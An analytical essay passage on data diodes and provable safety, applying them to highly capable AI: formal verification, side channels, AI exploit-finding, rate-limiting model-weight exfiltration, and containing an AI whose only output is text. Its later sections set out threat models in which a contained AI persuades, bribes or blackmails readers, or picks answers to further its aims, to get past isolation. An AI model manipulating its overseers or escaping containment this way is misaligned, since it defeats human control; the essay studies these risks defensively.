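Agencies outside the nuclear industry also treat the diode as one part of a larger system. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) says that connecting networks of different security levels involves more than "implementing a data diode". It also lists content filters, malware scanners, identity checks and audit logs among the common technologies for the job.

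NCSC tells operators to strengthen the boundary around industrial systems that are hard to update. InfraShield, a security company that works with nuclear plants, takes this as a reason for small reactors to buy data diodes. That recommendation goes somewhat further than NCSC's advice.

Evaluators and agencies trust a properly built link to stop data from travelling backwards through it, largely regardless of the attacker's skill. They rely on filters, updates, inspections and trustworthy staff, not the link, to check the data that crosses, protect the computers at either end, and keep people from carrying information around the link. A more capable attacker has a better chance against all of these safeguards.

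## What changes when the attacker is a highly capable AI?

The idea that some barriers hold against any attacker also appears in AI safety research. Some researchers expect AI systems to become far better at hacking than any person and hope to contain them with machines that an AI provably cannot misuse.

### Mathematical proof as a barrier

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue in *Provably safe systems* that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what's provably impossible". They propose that computers, drones and DNA synthesis machines should act only after checking a mathematical proof that the action follows a set of safety rules.

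An AI system could write these proofs itself, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one. A proof checker for MetaMath, a formal language for mathematics, needs only about 300 lines of Python, and it rejects a false proof whoever wrote it. People would have to trust the checker and the rules, but not the AI. A data diode works similarly, since one small part that the owner can inspect limits what large, untrusted computers can do.

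Tegmark and Omohundro also argue that anything without a proof of safety is unsafe. A computer has finitely many possible states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, some sequence of events violates that property, and a capable enough AI may find it. This is correct in principle, but a proof may exist and be too long for anyone to find, so an engineer who lacks one can't conclude that the system has a flaw.

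Proofs about software also depend on the hardware behaving as its designers intended. Tegmark and Omohundro mention an attack in which someone hides a tiny capacitor in a chip. Each time a rare instruction runs, it adds a little charge, and the full capacitor opens a back door. They would like devices to detect tampering and erase their own keys, ideally with a proof that the sensors catch every physically possible attack. They list this as a problem for future research, and note that an attacker could trigger such defences to disable a device.

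*Governable AI* (2025) makes a bolder claim, that cryptography is unbreakable even for an AI with "infinite intelligence" as long as certain assumptions hold. One assumption concerns hash functions, which turn a file of any length into a short value of, say, 256 bits. It is that two different files will practically never produce the same value. There are more possible files than values, so some files must share one. Users are safe only because finding two such files is very hard, and infinite intelligence would presumably find them. The attack on HAWK showed how a better method can reduce this kind of difficulty. The protection from a missing fibre doesn't depend on a problem being hard to solve, so it is a better example of what Tegmark and Omohundro have in mind.

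### Does the proof describe this machine?

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world. He gives the example of the Perseverance rover's 2021 Mars landing, for which engineers used PropCheck to prove that the landing software had no internal faults of certain kinds. The proof didn't cover the landing itself, or even a defective transistor in the computer. Dickson cites an analysis that attributes about 20% of the risk of failure on Mars missions to software, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of that risk.

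Dickson also asks how anyone would know that a given machine matches the one in the proof. It might have a manufacturing defect or a secret back door, and checking every wire could mean taking it apart. He concludes that guarantees about physical devices would need intensive, continuous inspection. Owners of data diodes have the same problem on a much smaller scale with a sealed transceiver. A diode has few parts to compare with its diagram, and the inspector is mostly looking for something that should not be there.

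Some of the proofs Dickson says are infeasible are harder than the ones his opponents proposed. He argues that proving a DNA sequence harmless would require simulating whole human bodies for years. Omohundro replied, in a comment on a later post, that he and Tegmark had assumed a machine that refuses any sequence not on a list approved by something like a biosafety board. Proving that a machine obeys a list is far easier than proving that everything on the list is safe. The owner of an inward link takes the same approach by having the receiver accept only temperature readings of a fixed length.

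*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) developed the idea into a three-part design. A world model predicts what an action would do, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI's proposals against both. Nora Ammann, one of the group, responded to critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). She accepts that no model matches the world exactly, but says it only has to err on the safe side. For example, a model can predict that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without predicting its exact value.

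A diode's owner doesn't need to calculate how much light the receiving sensor gives off, as long as it always stays below what the other end can detect. That is hard to guarantee. The makers of optical isolators also had a limit for light travelling backwards, and the parts exceeded it when researchers used a laser that the makers had not planned for.

One critic who attended the workshop where Dalrymple and colleagues drafted their paper called it "risible" to claim that useful models of this kind are feasible, and asked for a demonstration. The criticism seems fair for an AI acting freely in the world, where a model would have to cover hospitals, markets and elections, but a short fibre between two circuit boards is much easier to model.

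### Physical effects that the designers missed

Rowhammer shows that a program can use an ordinary digital channel to cause a physical effect that the designers had dismissed. It is therefore too simple to say, as Omohundro does, that proofs about software are enough if an attacker can use only the digital channels that the designers provided. An attacker more intelligent than the designers might find effects that no human has noticed.

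Alexander (2025), in *Testing AI's GeoGuessr Genius*, describes the view that a sufficiently intelligent AI could do things that seem impossible to humans, including "crossing air gaps". He paraphrases its holders as saying that everything is "physically impossible when you're 800 IQ points too dumb" to work it out. A chimpanzee in a tall tree might feel safe from humans because it cannot imagine ladders, chainsaws or helicopters. Yampolskiy, in *On Controllability of AI* (2020), quotes a related worry from the AI researcher Ben Goertzel that the relevance of a safety proof based on current physics "might go out the window when physics next gets revised".

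Alexander also gives the sceptics' answer, that humans may already be able to imagine most of what is possible, even if they cannot build it. He tested this by asking OpenAI's model o3 to work out where photographs were taken. From a picture of rocks on a Himalayan hillside, it correctly named a spot near Gorak Shep in Nepal. Its guess for a featureless plain was about 110 miles off. It failed on a close-up of a lawn in Michigan, and for a photograph of brown water, the correct river was only its fourth guess. Its explanations mentioned grass, rock and the colour of the sky, which people can also use. *Intelligence Is Not Magic, But Your Threshold For “Magic” Is Pretty Low* describes a man with similar skills who identified Indonesia from a photograph of nothing but blue sky.

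These results suggest that people underestimate how much information a signal contains, although no analysis can extract information that isn't there. An owner who decides that a faint flicker in a power supply reveals nothing may therefore be wrong. Keeping the flicker from reaching the other side would be safer than relying on that judgment.

"Unknown physics" can mean either a new fundamental law or a consequence of a known law that nobody has worked out for a particular device. A new law seems an unlikely way through a data diode, because physicists have tested the behaviour of light and electricity at everyday energies extremely thoroughly. The failures involving blinded detectors, damaged isolators and leaky memory cells all came from unforeseen consequences of known laws, and a more capable attacker would probably find more of them.

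Such an effect would be more useful for stealing secrets than for giving commands. Behind an inward link, hostile software may already have arrived in the permitted direction, and the attacker can put any instrument at the outside end. Even a very faint effect could then leak a key. With an outward link, the signal has to travel into the plant, where an uninfected computer has no program to interpret it. The effect would have to be strong enough to change what the computer does, unless the attacker had an accomplice or planted software inside.

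Owners can also look for overlooked effects before a stronger attacker does. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky worries that when people first build an AI more capable than themselves, they will not get the "unlimited retries" that science usually allows. But a team can retry tests of a diode on a laboratory bench. It could give today's best AI models control of the software at both ends, fix whatever the models find, and test again with each new model.

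### Finding and exploiting flaws in 2026

An attacker breaks into a computer by finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a working attack that uses it. AI models have become good at both. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, the model that weakened HAWK, so they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later.

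Epoch AI, a research group, combined about 15 tests, most of which measure how well a model can write exploits. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

The gain in finding flaws is less clear. Across 21 major organisations, serious flaws recorded in May 2026 were 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so some of the increase may be due to more searching. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered the model as good as elite human researchers but said it had found no entirely new types of flaw. Other companies reported that it could combine several minor flaws into one serious attack.

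Epoch AI expected these counts to keep growing, because a flaw can take time to enter the public records after someone finds it. Much of this searching is defensive, since a recorded flaw can be fixed.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on simulated networks, where a model has to complete a whole attack by itself. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports a significant improvement over earlier models. Mythos Preview completed the attack on one network, Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it. AISI could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems, according to Tom Quinn of the news site DIGIT. Anthropic followed Mythos Preview in June with Mythos 5, which Epoch AI describes as modestly better at these tasks.

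### Which parts of the protection weaken

These results concern software, so they affect the parts of an installation very differently.

| Part of the installation | What a more capable attacker gains | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Missing return fibre | Nothing, if they can only run software | No part can carry the signal |
| Shared power supplies and reconfigurable chips | A better chance of finding a leak and using it efficiently | Separate supplies, fixed circuits |
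| Receiving program | New flaws, and exploits that work more reliably | A simple format and very little code |
| Proxy hosts and their management pages | New flaws, and ways to combine minor ones | Prompt updates, separate management on each side |
| Staff | More convincing requests, and more of them | Instruments inside the plant that confirm the facts |

Better exploits matter most for an attacker who can't see the results of an attempt, since a failed one may halt the receiver and end the attack. Better exploits also make slow updates more dangerous. When a manufacturer publishes a fix, attackers can compare the old and new versions of the program to find the flaw, then write an exploit for anyone who has not yet updated.

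Suppose a plant installs updates by hand every 90 days, and fixes come out at random times in between. If an attacker needs 30 days to turn a fix into an exploit, the average flaw leaves the plant exposed for 20 days. If an AI model can do it in one day, the average rises to 44 days. The diode works as well as before, but the computers behind it have become easier to attack.

Deceiving staff may become easier too. To impersonate a supplier, a person has to learn its products, its engineers' names and how they write. An AI model could do this research for hundreds of plants at once. Checking requests against instruments inside the plant would still help, because even a convincing email can't change their readings.

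### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, and they have the advantage of choosing how much code there is to search. Epoch AI's review gives the encouraging example of curl, a widely used program for transferring data. Curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world, and its developers had already used several AI tools on it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Earlier searches had apparently left little for a stronger model to find.

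The owner of a diode can aim for the same result with much less work. The transfer program lidi, with the outside code it relies on, is hundreds of times longer than pydiode, so an owner with a fixed budget for AI searches can check pydiode for flaws far more thoroughly. The owner can also run these searches before connecting the link, so an attacker, who starts later, has to find a flaw that all of them missed.

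A proof would be better still, because it covers inputs that no search has tried. For a receiver that accepts only six-digit readings, a proof might show that no sequence of incoming bytes can make the program write outside its own memory or stop accepting new messages.

Until recently, such proofs were too expensive for most buyers. Engineers have proved important properties of seL4, a small operating-system core, but Tegmark and Omohundro say this took "gargantuan effort". *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes that few software engineers could use the proof tools, and predicts that AI-written code will make proofs practical on a large scale. In a talk called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark reported that AI wrote programs with proofs of their correctness in 82% of tests in the language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. Failed attempts do little harm, because the checker rejects faulty proofs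 and the AI can try again.

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, a critic of the wider programme, supports using AI to build verified software, but he doesn't think it can replace other work on AI safety.

*Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) points out that even the seL4 proofs depend on documented assumptions, so an owner has to know what the proofs cover. The owner also has to specify the right rules. If the rules allow any pump speed up to 3,000 revolutions per minute, a verified receiver will accept 3,000 even when the pump has no water in it.

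### Guarding the weights of an AI model

AI developers have secrets to protect, including a model's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. An inward-only link seems like a natural defence, because training data could enter and nothing could leave.

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, sets out five levels of security for model weights. The highest level should withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For this level, the report recommends physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, completely isolated networks for training and research, and special hardware that could answer requests without releasing the weights. It also advises developers to keep fewer copies of the weights,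 give fewer people access to them and guard against insiders.

A service that answers users cannot be one-way, because the question has to reach the computer that holds the model's weights and the answer has to come back. Using one diode for questions and another for answers would still create a two-way connection. Useful answers also have to depend on the weights, so they reveal something about the weights.

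The developer can still limit how much data leaves. A slow link helps because weights are unusually large for a secret and would take a long time to send. Suppose a model takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits, and a typical answer has 3,000 characters, or 24,000 bits. The table shows how long an attacker would need to send out the weights if they could use the whole outgoing link.

| Outgoing link | Bits per second | Time to send the weights |
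|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gigabit connection | 1 billion | 4.4 hours |
| Public service, 1,000 answers a second | 24 million | 7.7 days |
| The election diode in the mint tin | 9,600 | 53 years |
| Research terminal, 10 answers a minute | 4,000 | 127 years |

If the hardware sets the link's speed, an attacker who only runs software cannot increase it. This limit works well for a small research group but poorly for a popular service, which in about a week sends out as much data as the whole model contains. Such a service would also need to check that its outgoing data actually consists of answers.

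A thief may not need every bit. Storing each number less precisely could cut the model's size to a quarter, reducing the 53 years to 13, and the model would usually still work fairly well. A thief who already has an encrypted copy needs only the key, which would take a fraction of a second to send through the mint-tin link. A page describing an important training method would take about two seconds. A competitor can also train an imitation on the service's normal answers, without breaking into anything.

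Developers are already working on such limits. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun limiting how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. *So you think you can airgap?*, a summary of a conference talk by Anthropic's Ziyad Edher, explains that a true air gap is impractical because researchers work remotely. They also need to run experiments on the computers that hold the weights, so the company cannot assume those computers are trustworthy. A limit at the edge of the network helps because it applies regardless of what the computers inside are doing. If software sets the limit, *AI Security Priorities* suggests proving that the software always enforces it.

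None of this checks the equipment inside. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) warns that American data centres rely on China for key components, many of which could be compromised. A component with a hidden radio would be a return path that bypasses the limited link. Somebody carrying a drive out of the building would bypass it too, so RAND's advice about copies and insiders matters as much as the link itself.

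### An AI whose only output is text

The developer might instead worry about what the AI itself could do. Suppose a highly capable model runs on an isolated network, and its only output is text for people to read. An outward link carries the text to a computer that only displays it as plain characters. If the format is simple enough and the receiver is verified, the AI would have very little chance of taking over that computer.

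The text then reaches a person, who becomes the receiving system. Like a computer receiving a message, the person interprets the text and may act on it, but people don't require input in a fixed format, and nobody can prove how they will respond. If the text persuades a reader to connect another cable, the outward link will still work perfectly. A comment on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* argues more generally that an AI that only answers questions can still act, by choosing answers that lead people to further its aims.

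An honest AI also creates a version of this problem, because its advice might be mistaken and a reader who trusts it could build the wrong part or close the wrong valve. Dickson notes that a chatbot's developer cannot know in advance how somebody will use a reply, which might end up in a private email or a political speech. To prove that a reply is harmless, the developer would have to model the people who read it.

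The problem becomes manageable if the AI can give only a few possible answers. An engineer might check that ten alloys are all safe to test, then ask the AI which to test next. The worst the AI can do is waste an experiment, however intelligent it is. Ten yes-or-no questions have 1,024 possible sets of answers, which would be tedious to check. There are about 10²⁹⁵⁴ possible 2,000-character messages in an alphabet of 30 symbols, and nobody can check them all.

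For some tasks, a program can read the output instead of a person. If the AI must prove a theorem that people have already written down, a proof checker can examine the proof and display only "valid" or "invalid", so nobody would see any persuasive message in the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro stress that this sort of check works whether or not the AI shares its users' goals.

Most questions people want to ask a highly capable AI don't have answers that a short program can check. A government that asks how to respond to an epidemic needs reasons as well as a verdict, and those reasons might mislead it. When Ammann defended guaranteed safe AI, one commenter asked how anybody could build even a cautious model of human psychology, or specify that an AI must not exploit that psychology. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves expect AI systems to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery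 or blackmail. An organisation can require two people to approve any action, or make them wait a day and consult someone who hasn't read the text. These precautions would probably catch some bad advice, but a sufficiently persuasive text might convince both people and still seem convincing the next day.
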